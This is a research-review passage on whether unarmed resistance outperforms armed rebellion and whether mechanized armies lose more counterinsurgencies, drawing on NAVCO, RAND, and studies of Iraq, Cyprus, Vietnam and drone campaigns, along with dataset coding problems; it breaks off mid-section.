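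Erica Chenoweth did not expect to find that unarmed mass resistance succeeds more often than armed resistance. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth went to a workshop on nonviolent struggle in 2006 and kept thinking of failures such as Tiananmen Square. Maria Stephan, another participant, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question.

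### The campaigns in the data

Their dataset, Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), covers campaigns to remove a government, expel a foreign occupier or win independence for a territory. It leaves out movements with other aims, such as the American civil rights movement. It counts a campaign as successful if the campaign achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and discernibly contributed to that result. Large concessions short of the aim, such as limited autonomy, count as limited success.

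The violent campaigns come mostly from a list of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so they include conventional wars as well as insurgencies. Counting only insurgencies could raise or lower the 26 percent success rate. Rebels won 11 percent of irregular wars in Balcells and Kalyvas's data, but 36 percent of finished insurgencies in RAND's.

The original count also treated unfinished campaigns as failures, including West Papua's struggle against Indonesia, which began in 1964. This biases the count against guerrillas, because their wars last so long. But when Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted only the 565 campaigns since 1900 that had ended by 2019, the gap between unarmed and armed success rates was almost the same.

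| Main method | Success | Limited success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 51 percent | 16 percent | 33 percent |
| Violent | 26 percent | 12 percent | 61 percent |

The odds of full success were about three times as high for the nonviolent campaigns.

### How people without weapons might win

Unarmed campaigns are easier to join than armed ones, so they draw more people, from more parts of society. A guerrilla has to leave home, live rough and be willing to kill, while almost anyone can stay away from work or boycott a shop. In Latin America, people have protested by banging pots inside their own homes. Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reported that nonviolent campaigns had on average about four times as many participants as violent ones.

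A large and varied crowd is likely to include relatives, neighbors and colleagues of the people who keep the government running. In 2000, Serbs from all over the country came to Belgrade to demand that Slobodan Milošević leave power, and police ignored an order to fire on them. Chenoweth told Harvard Magazine that some officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd.

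Defection happens when soldiers, police, officials or workers refuse to keep serving their side. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that guerrillas make defection less likely because they threaten the lives of the people they need to win over. A soldier who deserts to an armed group risks being killed by either side. Soldiers have less to fear from an unarmed movement, and officials may be more willing to bargain with people who are not killing their colleagues.

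A government can also hurt itself by using violence, an effect Stephan and Chenoweth call backfire. When troops shoot unarmed people, bystanders may join the protests, foreign governments may impose sanctions, and some of the ruler's own supporters may stop obeying. A government that shoots at guerrillas can more easily claim self-defense.

Defections can also start outside the security forces. In South Africa, many white business owners voiced support for the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. During Sudan's 2019 revolution, important political players stopped cooperating with the government. If enough people stop cooperating, the ruler has too few people left to carry out orders.

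### What the data say about defection

Stephan and Chenoweth first looked at 234 campaigns that governments had met with violence. With other factors equal, the odds of success rather than failure were about 6.4 times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones. Leaving limited successes aside, if a violent campaign had a 20 percent chance of success, a comparable nonviolent one would have roughly a 60 percent chance.

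Security force defections seem to help nonviolent campaigns a great deal. Among the 94 nonviolent campaigns with complete data, the odds of success were about 46 times as high when large parts of the army or police stopped carrying out orders. For violent campaigns, defections made no statistically significant difference. But the data include defections up to the end of a campaign and don't show whether they came before the government started to collapse, and some soldiers surely changed sides because the ruler had already lost.

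The link between nonviolence and defection is weaker than the theory suggests. The estimated odds of a major security force defection were about 1.5 times as high in nonviolent campaigns, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.6, so there may be no effect. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no such defection.

The sixfold advantage is an estimate for campaigns that were alike in security force defections, so those defections can't explain it. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials may have changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

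The evidence for backfire is also indirect. Nonviolent campaigns coped with repression better than violent ones did, but repression didn't significantly raise their chances.

Foreign help did follow the pattern found in studies of insurgencies. Support from a foreign state nearly tripled violent campaigns' odds of success, though the result was only borderline statistically significant. Nonviolent campaigns got no detectable benefit from such support. Stephan and Chenoweth suspect that activists with a foreign backer put less effort into winning local support. If so, losing a sponsor would hurt an unarmed movement less than an armed one, as long as people kept taking part.

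### The 3.5 percent rule

Many activists know this research through the "3.5 percent rule," which holds that no government has survived once 3.5 percent of its population took part in a campaign's peak event. The Commons Library, an online collection for activists, traces the rule to a 2013 talk by Chenoweth, which built on earlier work by the political scientist Mark Lichbach. The figure counts people at one event, usually a mass demonstration, rather than everyone who took part over the whole campaign. In the United States, 3.5 percent would be nearly 12 million people.

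The 3.5 percent rule has at least two exceptions, Brunei and Bahrain. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth 2024) reports that Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed decisively even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent participation.

Chenoweth calls the number a rule of thumb and warns against treating it as a target. Organization, leadership and momentum probably matter as much as turnout, and movements often need them to attract that many people. The campaigns the rule is based on took place before anyone knew about it, and mostly before social media. A movement that gathers a crowd by posting a date online may reach the same number without having built any of the organization that earlier movements had.

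### Whether popular movements choose nonviolence

Movements may choose nonviolence because they already have wide public support. Dahl, Gates and colleagues (2021) argue in *Accounting for numbers* that nonviolence works better for groups that can bring out large numbers of people, while groups with few potential supporters may have better prospects with violence. If so, nonviolent campaigns succeed more often partly because their causes are more popular.

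Repression could add to the difference in success rates. Syria's uprising began without weapons in 2011, but the government attacked it with its military and the conflict became a civil war. If movements tend to take up arms against the most ruthless governments, violent campaigns will face harder opponents on average.

Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do far better when researchers account for the type of government, its repression and its military capacity. But these controls don't measure how popular the movement was before it chose its methods. Controlling for the number of participants wouldn't solve the problem either, because nonviolence is supposed to work by attracting participants, so that control would remove part of the effect along with the bias.

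East Timor is a useful case because the same population tried both methods. After Indonesia invaded in 1975, guerrillas fought from the mountains. By 1980 the Indonesian army had crushed them, and nearly a third of the population had died. From 1988 a clandestine network in which students were prominent led nonviolent protests. In 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker's footage of the shooting caused outrage around the world. In a 1999 referendum, almost 80 percent of voters chose independence.

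But the opponent had also changed. Indonesia's dictator, Suharto, fell in 1998, and the new president faced a strained economy and heavy foreign pressure to settle the dispute. The guerrillas had also survived in small numbers. Stephan and Chenoweth make a good case that the protests helped create the foreign pressure, but it is hard to say how similar protests would have fared against Suharto in 1980.

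### Movements crushed at the start

Stephan and Chenoweth say their study's major limitation is that the data may leave out movements that governments crushed before anyone outside noticed them. To reduce the problem, they asked experts on nonviolent conflict to identify missing cases.

At a 53 percent success rate, about 56 of the 106 nonviolent campaigns in a later version of the dataset succeeded. To bring that rate down to the 26 percent for violent campaigns, the dataset would have to be missing about 110 nonviolent failures, more than all the nonviolent campaigns it contains. But 36 missing failures would be enough to halve the gap.

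Some failed armed campaigns are missing too. A rebel band that police rounded up in its first month would not have caused 1,000 battle deaths, so it would not be in the civil war data. The bias affects both sides of the comparison, and nobody knows which side it affects more.

### Stones, firebombs and armed allies

Many of the campaigns that Stephan and Chenoweth call nonviolent included some rioting. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (Anisin, 2020) puts unarmed violence in its own categories, adds twentieth-century cases that earlier work left out, and extends the data back to 1800.

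| Type of campaign | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 48 percent |
| Unarmed violence, such as throwing stones | 61 percent |
| Unarmed violence in reaction to state violence | 60 percent |
| Fully violent | 30 percent |

Anisin concludes that nonviolent campaigns succeed less than half the time. But all three kinds of unarmed campaign succeeded more often than fully violent ones. The new categories therefore challenge the case for strict nonviolence much more than the claim that unarmed masses succeed more often than armed rebels.

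The categories also have problems. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, point out that Anisin classifies Madagascar's campaign of 1991 to 1993 as unarmed violence, although news reports mentioned rock-throwing in only 2 percent of its 147 events. They also suspect that movement size explains much of the pattern, because large movements are more likely to succeed, to include some people who throw stones, and to have reporters there to see it. Anisin's reply, *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance* (2021), defends the separate category and describes how unarmed violence can help a campaign succeed.

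Onken and colleagues also object to Anisin's nineteenth-century cases, which include many violent campaigns, most of them successful, but no nonviolent ones. They think these cases make armed struggle look more effective than it is today, because rebels then had weapons closer to those of governments. In Lyall and Wilson's data, by contrast, incumbents defeated about 80 percent of insurgencies before the First World War. The two lists must contain very different wars, so neither reliably shows how armed rebels in general fared in the nineteenth century.

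The evidence on organized armed groups differs from the evidence on stone-throwing. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined the 106 nonviolent campaigns and found no benefit from a simultaneous armed struggle. Campaigns with armed groups alongside them had fewer participants, and smaller campaigns tended to succeed less often. Violence may have kept people at home, though armed groups may also form where protest has failed to attract many people. According to the Commons Library, Chenoweth's later work finds the effects of unarmed violence more ambiguous, so the two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest.

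### The fall in success since 2010

People started 96 nonviolent campaigns of this kind between 2010 and 2019, up from the previous record of 60 in the decade before. But Chenoweth found that far fewer of them succeeded.

| | Earlier | 2010 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of nonviolent campaigns | 65 percent (1990s) | under 34 percent |
| Average share of the population at the peak | 2.7 percent (1990s) | 1.3 percent |
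| Nonviolent campaigns with a violent fringe | 30 to 35 percent (1970s to 2010) | more than half |

Violent campaigns succeeded even less often, only 8 percent of the time, so the nonviolent advantage grew to about four to one. The count ends before the Taliban's victory in 2021. Harvard Magazine still gave the figure of under 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns in 2025. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that mass movements for democracy have been defeated in about 90 percent of cases since 2010. The lab's figure covers only democracy movements, which may account for some of the difference.

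In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements themselves. They had become smaller, and they relied too much on demonstrations, which disrupt a government less than strikes do. Social media helped them gather a crowd quickly but not build an organization that could plan or negotiate, and it made activists easier to watch. Governments also sent infiltrators to provoke violence as an excuse for a crackdown.

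By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on a decline in defections, especially by security forces. Governments now train soldiers and police to resist appeals from the crowd and purge officers whose loyalty they doubt. Some bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan did from Russia. Greater brutality seems a less likely cause. Waging Nonviolence (2017), a news site about protest movements, reports Chenoweth's finding that governments carried out mass killings against 23 percent of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68 percent of violent ones, and that such killings of nonviolent resisters had become less common.

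Some of the decline may reflect better reporting. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn about events that once went unreported. If researchers now record small, failed movements that they would have missed in 1970, the average size and success rate in the data will fall even if movements are as effective as ever. Better reporting is less likely to explain the decline for violent campaigns, since a civil war with 1,000 battle deaths was already hard to miss in 1970.

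### A ruler who depends on people

The case for unarmed resistance assumes that a ruler needs the cooperation of people who can refuse it. Onken and colleagues trace the idea to Gene Sharp, the best-known theorist of nonviolent action, who argued that even the most repressive state relies on its people's obedience. Bahrain's monarchy, however, could draw on soldiers from another country, who were less likely to have relatives among the protesters.

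A movement can sometimes create the ties it lacks. Few East Timorese had any influence over the army that occupied them, so activists learned Indonesian, studied at Indonesian universities and protested alongside Indonesians who also wanted Suharto gone. If soldiers won't defect, Chenoweth advises movements to try to win over business leaders and other groups whose support for the government is weaker.

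Workers have this power too, if the government can't easily replace them. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus, and the government closed all but three checkpoints. The strike worked because Hong Kong needed its nurses, but an AI-run opponent might not need human workers or soldiers.

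## Whether machines themselves cause defeat

An army that replaces soldiers with machines has fewer people who might refuse an order, but if Lyall and Wilson are right, it also becomes worse at defeating insurgents. Their main evidence is that incumbents with more vehicles per soldier won fewer wars after 1918, and researchers disagree about why. The vehicles may themselves cause defeats. They may have spread at the same time as something else that hurt incumbents, such as the loss of the local allies that colonial powers had relied on. Or they may do harm only because they keep soldiers from learning who the insurgents are. If so, a machine that gathers information could help an incumbent.

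### Longer wars

Caverley and Sechser (2017), in *Military Technology and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, linked mechanized government forces to longer civil wars. They reason that a mechanized army must either use violence indiscriminately and lose local support, or let insurgents operate "with relative impunity" (quoted in Mehrl 2023, *Rage and the Machines*).

Even if vehicles make wars longer, they could either hurt or help the government's chance of winning. Suppose that a government has a 10 percent chance of winning each year and the rebels have a 5 percent chance. Such wars last about 6.7 years on average, and the government wins two-thirds of them. If relying on tanks makes the rebels harder to find and halves the government's yearly chance, wars average 10 years and the government wins only half. If tanks instead keep the rebels from storming the capital and halve their yearly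 chance, wars average 8 years and the government wins 80 percent.

Mehrl also cites contrary research on duration, which found that governments that import heavy weapons kill more rebels, and that the survivors then become more likely to give up.

### Harm to civilians

Researchers can test one step of Lyall and Wilson's argument without knowing who wins. If soldiers in vehicles can't tell insurgents from bystanders, they should harm more bystanders. Van Wie and Walden (2023), in *Excessive Force or Armored Restraint*, found the opposite in Iraq. For each month from 2004 to 2008, they recorded how mechanized the American and British battalions in each district were. Both armies rotated their units, so different kinds of unit served in the same places. Mechanized units were associated with significantly fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, and Van Wie thinks this difference probably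 spared hundreds of Iraqis.

They argue that armor gives soldiers time to think. A foot patrol that comes under fire has to shoot back at once at any place the enemy might be, and may call in artillery or aircraft. An armored crew can wait while its commander checks the target, and its stabilized gun is more accurate. This works only if the crew wants to spare civilians and the insurgents lack modern antitank missiles.

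Mechanized units may instead have caused fewer civilian casualties because their soldiers spent less time among civilians and so had fewer chances to shoot one by mistake. If so, Lyall and Wilson could still be right that these units learn less. Van Wie cautions that the result concerns casualties and does not show which units were better at defeating insurgents.

Mehrl studied many more wars, from 1989 to 2016, but in less detail. For each pairing of a government and a rebel group, the study counts the civilians that each side deliberately killed each year. It compares each pairing with itself over time, so lasting features such as terrain and military culture can't explain the results. The table shows the estimated change in civilian deaths when a government goes from no armored vehicles to roughly one for every 21 soldiers, a higher ratio than in about 90% of observations.

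| Who killed the civilians | Estimated change in deaths | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government | About 80 fewer | Could easily be zero |
| Rebels, without controls | About 190 more | Statistically significant |
| Rebels, with controls | About 590 more | Statistically significant |

Mehrl had expected the result for rebels, reasoning that armor strengthens the government, civilians shift their support to the side they expect to win, and rebels then use force to get the food and silence that people once gave them willingly. For governments, Mehrl thinks two effects offset each other. Mechanized soldiers know less about whom to target, but they have less need to coerce civilians who already expect the government to win.

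That account of the government's behavior is hard to disprove because it would fit a rise, a fall or no change in killings. Vehicle counts also change slowly, so a study that relies on changes over time has little variation to analyze. Mehrl did check accidental deaths in combat separately and found no link with mechanization either.

The rise in killings by rebels is the more useful result, but the two estimates differ by a factor of three, and a government may buy armor because a rebellion is becoming more violent. Iraqis gave more tips after insurgents killed civilians, so if vehicles do push rebels into killing civilians, they may indirectly bring the government more information, which Lyall and Wilson's argument doesn't account for.

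### Tanks in Ramadi

*It's All the Rage* (Smith and Toronto 2010) rejects Lyall and Wilson's conclusion outright and puts more weight on how an army uses its units. Armor also protects soldiers from insurgents who have heavy weapons or start to fight as a regular army.

Van Wie's most detailed case is Ramadi, a city in western Iraq. When a brigade of the 1st Armored Division arrived in 2006, insurgents controlled most of the city and launched close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade used Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles to drive the insurgents out of one area after another and repel their counterattacks. As it gained control, it set up 12 outposts in the city and sent out more foot patrols. Attacks fell steadily over the nine-month deployment, and information from local people helped the soldiers find the remaining cells. Coalition forces harmed civilians in a little over four incidents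 a month, about the same as under the previous brigade, which had largely stayed out of the city.

Van Wie and Walden infer that the best mix depends on how strong the insurgents are. While insurgents hold a neighborhood in force, few people dare to talk, so foot patrols risk soldiers' lives and learn little. Once the army clears the area, the remaining insurgents hide among civilians, and tips become more useful than armor.

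Ramadi counts against the idea that an army full of tanks is bound to fail. But the brigade did much of what Lyall and Wilson recommend. It left its big bases, lived among the population and patrolled on foot. The case fits the view that vehicles do harm only when soldiers stay inside them. We can't tell from Ramadi how much the brigade's methods mattered, because local tribes were turning against Al Qaeda in the same months.

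Ramadi is one of several exceptions to the pattern that Lyall and Wilson saw in their two divisions. In the same early period of the war, other parts of the heavily armored 1st Armored Division used similar methods with some success, while the much lighter 82nd Airborne Division failed to adopt them.

### An infantry garrison in Cyprus

An army that fights mostly on foot can also fail. *Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* (Scarinzi, 2021) examines Britain's campaign in Cyprus from 1955 to 1959 against EOKA, an underground organization that wanted to unite the island with Greece. EOKA had almost 300 trained fighters and about 750 helpers in village groups. By December 1956, Britain had nearly 31,000 soldiers there, along with thousands of police. The British had no tanks, only 50 to 60 light scout cars, and in the mountains they often left those behind and used mules or horses.

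Lyall and Wilson counted each country's whole army, so they put Britain in this war at the second most mechanized of their four levels. The garrison itself had about 500 to 600 soldiers per vehicle at the end of 1956, which would put it one level lower.

Scarinzi divides Lyall and Wilson's argument into three causal links and checks each one. If the argument is right, many soldiers on foot win civilians' trust and therefore information, information leads to selective violence, and selective violence defeats the insurgents. In Cyprus, all three links were weak or missing.

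Greek Cypriots, about 80 percent of the population, rarely volunteered information. Most supported union with Greece, and EOKA killed suspected informers. EOKA's agents inside the police told it which officers to assassinate. The British replaced unreliable Greek policemen with members of the Turkish minority, few of whom spoke Greek. The island had only 106 police stations for 639 towns and villages.

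The British still learned a great deal about EOKA, and almost none of it depended on trust. Soldiers captured the 250,000-word diary of its commander, Georgios Grivas, which described how the organization worked. They followed EOKA couriers to hidden mail drops. Prisoners, many of them very young, talked to avoid the death penalty, which had become mandatory for carrying a gun.

British forces used fairly selective violence, but they had held back even before their intelligence improved in mid-1956. Scarinzi attributes much of this restraint to fear of bad publicity. Journalists were watching, and Greece, a fellow NATO member, was ready to raise abuses at the United Nations. The British hurt EOKA badly, but it recovered more than once. The war ended in 1959 because Greece and Turkey agreed on independence for Cyprus, which Greece accepted for fear that Turkey would otherwise divide the island.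 Britain kept its military bases there.

Scarinzi calls this an easy test that the theory failed. The test was somewhat harder than that, since the garrison wasn't at the least mechanized level even by its own numbers. Lyall and Wilson also claim only that armies with fewer vehicles win more often, and one draw can't refute that claim. Their argument doesn't require affection between soldiers and civilians, because many of the nineteenth-century armies they describe were brutal. The searches that produced the diary and the prisoners needed many men on foot to surround mountain areas and comb through them. The case does show that foot soldiers don't guarantee cooperation, and that an incumbent can get good information from people who hate it.

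### The loss of local allies

Scarinzi thinks politics explains the outcome better, and draws on MacDonald's *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013) and on Smith and Toronto. In their view, incumbents began to lose more often in the twentieth century because the principle of self-determination spread. Other states became more willing to help rebels, colonial rulers found it harder to recruit local allies, and governments faced more criticism for using brute force.

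Cyprus fits this closely. Mayors on the left and right told the British in 1955 that they would support only self-determination and union with Greece. Turkish Cypriot leaders helped Britain for a while, then took their lead from Turkey and demanded partition. Britain had used harsher methods to defeat insurgents in Malaya and Kenya, where reporters had much less freedom and the insurgents had no foreign government to protest on their behalf.

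MacDonald's explanation competes with Lyall and Wilson's mainly over the decline since the nineteenth century. Empires lost their local partners in roughly the same decades that armies acquired trucks and tanks, so comparing wars before and after 1918 can't separate the effects of the two changes. Lyall and Wilson acknowledged the political changes but argued that armies that relied more on soldiers than on machines still did better. Their strongest reply is that heavily mechanized armies had worse records than lightly mechanized ones in the same decade, which a worldwide change in ideas can't explain by itself.

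That comparison leaves some doubt, because self-determination didn't affect all incumbents equally. A rich country occupying a colony in the 1950s would have had many vehicles and few willing local allies. Lyall and Wilson controlled for foreign occupation, but not for how many local people worked with the occupier. But many of the smaller states whose records declined about as much were fighting rebels at home, and had less obvious reasons to lose local allies.

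The two explanations also overlap. Local allies are valuable partly because they know who the insurgents are, so an army that loses them has less information even if it has no vehicles. MacDonald's account and Lyall and Wilson's could both be right that incumbents came to know less about the people they ruled, and differ only on why.

### Bombers and drones

Vehicle counts don't distinguish between machines that limit what soldiers learn and machines that add to it. A tank separates its crew from the people outside, but a camera may reveal more than the crew could have learned on foot. The best evidence on firepower used without much local knowledge comes from Vietnam. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) uses an accident in how the United States chose where to bomb.

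An American computer combined the answers to a long questionnaire about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded the score to a letter grade. Two almost equally secure hamlets could get different grades if their scores fell on either side of a rounding point. Planners saw only the grade, so the hamlet with the worse one was likely to be bombed more. Since little else separated such hamlets, later differences between them probably came from the bombing. Dell and Querubin found that the bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced people's participation in noncommunist civic groups.

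This system gathered plenty of data, but its grades rated the security of hamlets and did not identify individual insurgents. Dell and Querubin's result also conflicts with Lyall's finding that attacks fell in Chechen villages after Russian shelling. Their design is stronger because the rounding was arbitrary, while nobody can be sure how Russian gunners picked their targets.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The Marines on one side stationed small teams in hamlets alongside local militia, while the Army on the other relied more on overwhelming firepower. The Army's side plausibly had more insurgent attacks as a result, and people there had worse opinions of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This supports Lyall and Wilson's view of soldiers who live among civilians. But the comparison covers only one boundary,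 and the two services differed in much more than their number of vehicles.

American drones in Pakistan worked differently, because they could watch particular people for long periods before firing. *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) found that strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and fewer attacks on tribal elders. A strike may follow a burst of militant activity that would have died down anyway, so the timing alone doesn't prove that drones caused the drop in attacks.

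Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the whole program, including the surveillance between strikes. Before it began, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. They associate the program with 9 to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties each month. The damage from the strikes was too small to explain the whole drop. Surveillance reduced violence even without strikes, because insurgents who feared that a drone might be overhead moved around less, avoided communicating and began to distrust each other.

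Drones were only part of the cause. Mir and Moore also emphasize cooperation between the United States and Pakistan, and Mir (2018) argues in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* that such campaigns succeed when a government knows the population in detail and can act quickly on what it learns. A drone's camera can follow a truck, but someone or something still has to work out who is in it. The studies also measure violence in only one region, and the Taliban won in Afghanistan even though the United States flew many drones there too.

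Insurgents now have drones too. In Myanmar, rebels used cheap commercial models to drop bombs on army posts during the offensive that began in October 2023, and the army later expanded its own drone forces and use of jammers. In Sudan, both the army and the paramilitary force fighting it have drones, and in May 2025 drone strikes hit Port Sudan, far from the front lines. Both wars differ from Pakistan, where only one side could watch from the air. They are also poor tests of Lyall and Wilson's theory, because much of the fighting has been over towns and bases.

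### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The evidence so far best fits the view that machines affect outcomes largely through information. Tanks succeeded in Ramadi once other soldiers also worked on foot, bombing hamlets according to their grades backfired, and drones that watched individuals reduced attacks. But these cases come from different wars and use different measures of success, and the loss of local allies could still explain much of the long decline in counterinsurgents' success. Researchers could test the explanations through comparisons for which they imply different results.

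| Comparison | If vehicles themselves cause defeat | If vehicles only accompany it | If vehicles matter through information |
|---|---|---|---|
| An armored unit replaces infantry in the same district | Results get worse | No change | Results get worse if tips fall |
| An armored unit patrols on foot as often as infantry does | It still does worse | No difference | Little difference |
| Two incumbents have equally many local allies but different numbers of vehicles | The one with more vehicles does worse | No difference | The one with more vehicles does worse if it learns less |

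Much of the data for the first comparison already exists for Iraq. Van Wie and Walden know what kind of unit served in each district each month, and Shaver and Shapiro used declassified records of tips from civilians. Combining the two datasets would show whether civilians gave mechanized units fewer tips. Records of foot patrols would help separate the effect of the vehicles from the effect of commanders' choices. The comparison would explain only local violence, not who wins the war.

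To explain the decline since the nineteenth century, researchers would need to return to the 286 wars and count the vehicles sent to each one and the local soldiers, police and officials who served each incumbent. If Lyall and Wilson's effect disappeared with those figures, the vehicles were probably a sign of some other change. If it grew, their national counts had understated it. In Cyprus the national count instead inflated the effect, because it made a mostly infantry garrison that failed to win look more mechanized than it was.

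## How far coding, selection and hindsight produce the findings

Researchers have to decide who won a war before they can explain why, and Cyprus is hard to classify. Under Lyall and Wilson's rules, an incumbent that grants independence has lost, which would make Cyprus a British defeat. But a war is a draw if neither side gets everything it wanted, and Britain kept only its bases while EOKA got independence instead of union with Greece.

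### Draws and departures

The government's success rate in RAND's 73 finished insurgencies depends mostly on how one counts the 19 mixed results. The last column of the table also counts the two disputed victories that RAND credits to colonial governments as defeats, because the colonial power later left.

| Treatment of mixed results | Government success rate | With two colonial wins recoded as losses |
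|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 38 percent | 36 percent |
| Leave out | 52 percent | 48 percent |
| Count as successes | 64 percent | 62 percent |

Recoding two wars barely changes the overall win rate, but it changes the colonial record from two wins in eight decided wars to none. Findings about small groups of wars are sensitive to how one or two of them are coded.

RAND scores Kenya as a government victory although Britain left. A blogger writing as Fabius Maximus (2015) objected to this in the comments on *A Lesson About Counterinsurgency That Could Change America's Future*. The argument for recoding such cases as insurgent victories is that insurgents fight colonial rulers to make them leave. But Britain had crushed the Mau Mau revolt by 1956 and did not leave until 1963, and it also left many colonies that had no insurgency. If Britain would have left Kenya anyway, its departure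 is weak evidence of who won the war.

RAND's *Paths to Victory* seems to treat colonial wars unevenly. It counts Kenya as a government victory, but its statistics exclude 12 end-of-colonialism and end-of-apartheid wars that were presumably government defeats. This makes governments look more successful.

Even a clear military victory can be hard to code. Lyall and Wilson list the Boer War as a British win, but one could reasonably call it a draw. The 1902 peace treaty promised the Boers eventual self-government, and in 1910 Louis Botha, a former Boer commander, became the first prime minister of a united South Africa.

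Lyall and Wilson checked whether their treatment of draws had produced their results. Their main model puts losses, draws and wins on a single scale, so it can't allow for a factor that makes draws more common at the expense of both wins and losses. To check for this, they reran the analysis with only two outcomes, first win or no win, then defeat or no defeat. Heavily mechanized armies still did worse. The treatment of draws greatly affects the government win rate, but it apparently has much less effect on which governments win.

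### One Afghan war or four

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, show how much depends on the rule for deciding when a war ends. Many datasets list a single war in Afghanistan from 1978 on, because the fighting never stopped for long. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl would count a new war whenever rebels take power and the new government faces armed resistance of its own, which gives new wars in 1992, 1996 and 2001.

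| Rule | Afghan wars, 1978 to 2021 | Average length | Government defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One war while fighting continues | 1 | 43 years | 1 |
| A new war after each change of regime | 4 | 11 years | 4 |

Under the second rule, the Taliban appear once as a defeated government and twice as victorious insurgents. RAND's set of 30 insurgencies includes three of these wars, all government losses. A study that used the first rule and stopped in 2005 would have no Afghan outcome.

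Death thresholds cause a similar problem. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records some fighting in Colombia in every year from 1964 to 2013, but battle deaths reached 1,000 in only ten of those years, which fall into six separate spells. Researchers can count one war lasting half a century or up to six short ones, depending on how they treat the quieter years.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count whole wars or pairs, each consisting of the government and one rebel group. Cunningham and colleagues used pairs in *It Takes Two*, which suit questions about how particular groups behave. But in UCDP's data on pairs, the second Palestinian uprising against Israel appears as two conflicts in 2000 and five in 2001. Treating those five as independent evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. If every war in a dataset appeared five times, the confidence intervals would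 be less than half as wide as they should be. Statistical corrections can account for related cases only if the researcher recognizes that they are related.

Counting each pair of government and rebel group as a separate conflict can also make a government's success look like failure. When military pressure splits a rebel group, the splinter enters the data as a new conflict that the government failed to prevent. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran several published studies of civil war with their own list of wars, and the original results often weakened or disappeared.

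### Revolts that never become wars

All of these choices concern wars that were included in a dataset. Lyall and Wilson's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths excludes revolts that a government crushed early, and their minimum of 100 casualties on each side excludes insurgencies that a government destroyed while taking few casualties itself.

To see how this affects the results, suppose that strong states and weak states each face 100 revolts. The strong states crush 80 of theirs before deaths reach 1,000, and the weak states crush only 30.

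| | Strong states | Weak states |
|---|---|---|
| Revolts | 100 | 100 |
| Crushed early | 80 | 30 |
| Wars in the dataset | 20 | 70 |
| Insurgent victories | 8 | 21 |
| Insurgent success rate in the dataset | 40 percent | 30 percent |
| Insurgent success rate among all revolts | 8 percent | 21 percent |

In the dataset, insurgents won 29 of 90 wars, or 32 percent, but only about 15 percent of all revolts succeeded. Strong states also do better against insurgents than weak states do, but they look worse in the data because the few revolts that survive in strong states are the toughest.

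The same bias could affect Lyall and Wilson's main finding. If trucks and armored cars help an army reach a revolt in its first week, mechanized armies will have many easy victories that no dataset records, though nobody knows how many. An AI-run opponent with good surveillance might stop even more revolts at this stage, so the win rates of insurgencies that survived that stage would be a poor guide to a new revolt's chances.

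Expectations before a war also affect which cases can be studied. Rebels weigh their chances before fighting, as Getmansky argues, and a government that expects to lose may offer concessions first. The wars that break out are therefore mostly ones that both sides thought they might win. An obvious advantage, such as a huge army, may predict outcomes poorly even if it matters a lot, because it has already affected which wars happen. Selection causes the same problem when sponsors pick likely winners and when unarmed movements fail before anyone records them.

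Studies of insurgency use surprisingly different lists of wars. Nearly half of Lyall and Wilson's cases appear in none of the four datasets they drew on. They kept 76 percent of Fearon and Laitin's wars but only 45 percent of those in the Correlates of War list. Some of this difference is expected, because most of the datasets start in 1945 and many of the wars they list weren't guerrilla wars. But much of the evidence about insurgencies before 1945 therefore depends on one team's reading of the historical record. Lyall and Wilson also dropped wars whose records were missing or too contradictory, which may have removed the more obscure ones.

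### Significant variables that predict poorly

A factor can have a real effect on war and still be nearly useless for predicting it. *The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to statistical significance and too little to whether a variable improves predictions. With thousands of observations, even a small effect can be statistically significant. In Fearon and Laitin's data, lower income clearly goes with a higher risk of civil war. But even in poor countries the risk in any one year is low, so the best guess for almost any country is that no war will start that year.

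A fair test of a model's predictions uses cases that played no part in building the model, which statisticians call out-of-sample prediction. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) tested Fearon and Laitin's model this way. It used the model's estimates for 1999 to calculate the risk of a new war in each country over the next ten years. The test covered 1,310 observations, each for one country in one year, and 40 new conflicts. The table shows how the model performed when the estimated risk needed to raise an alarm was set high and when it was set low.

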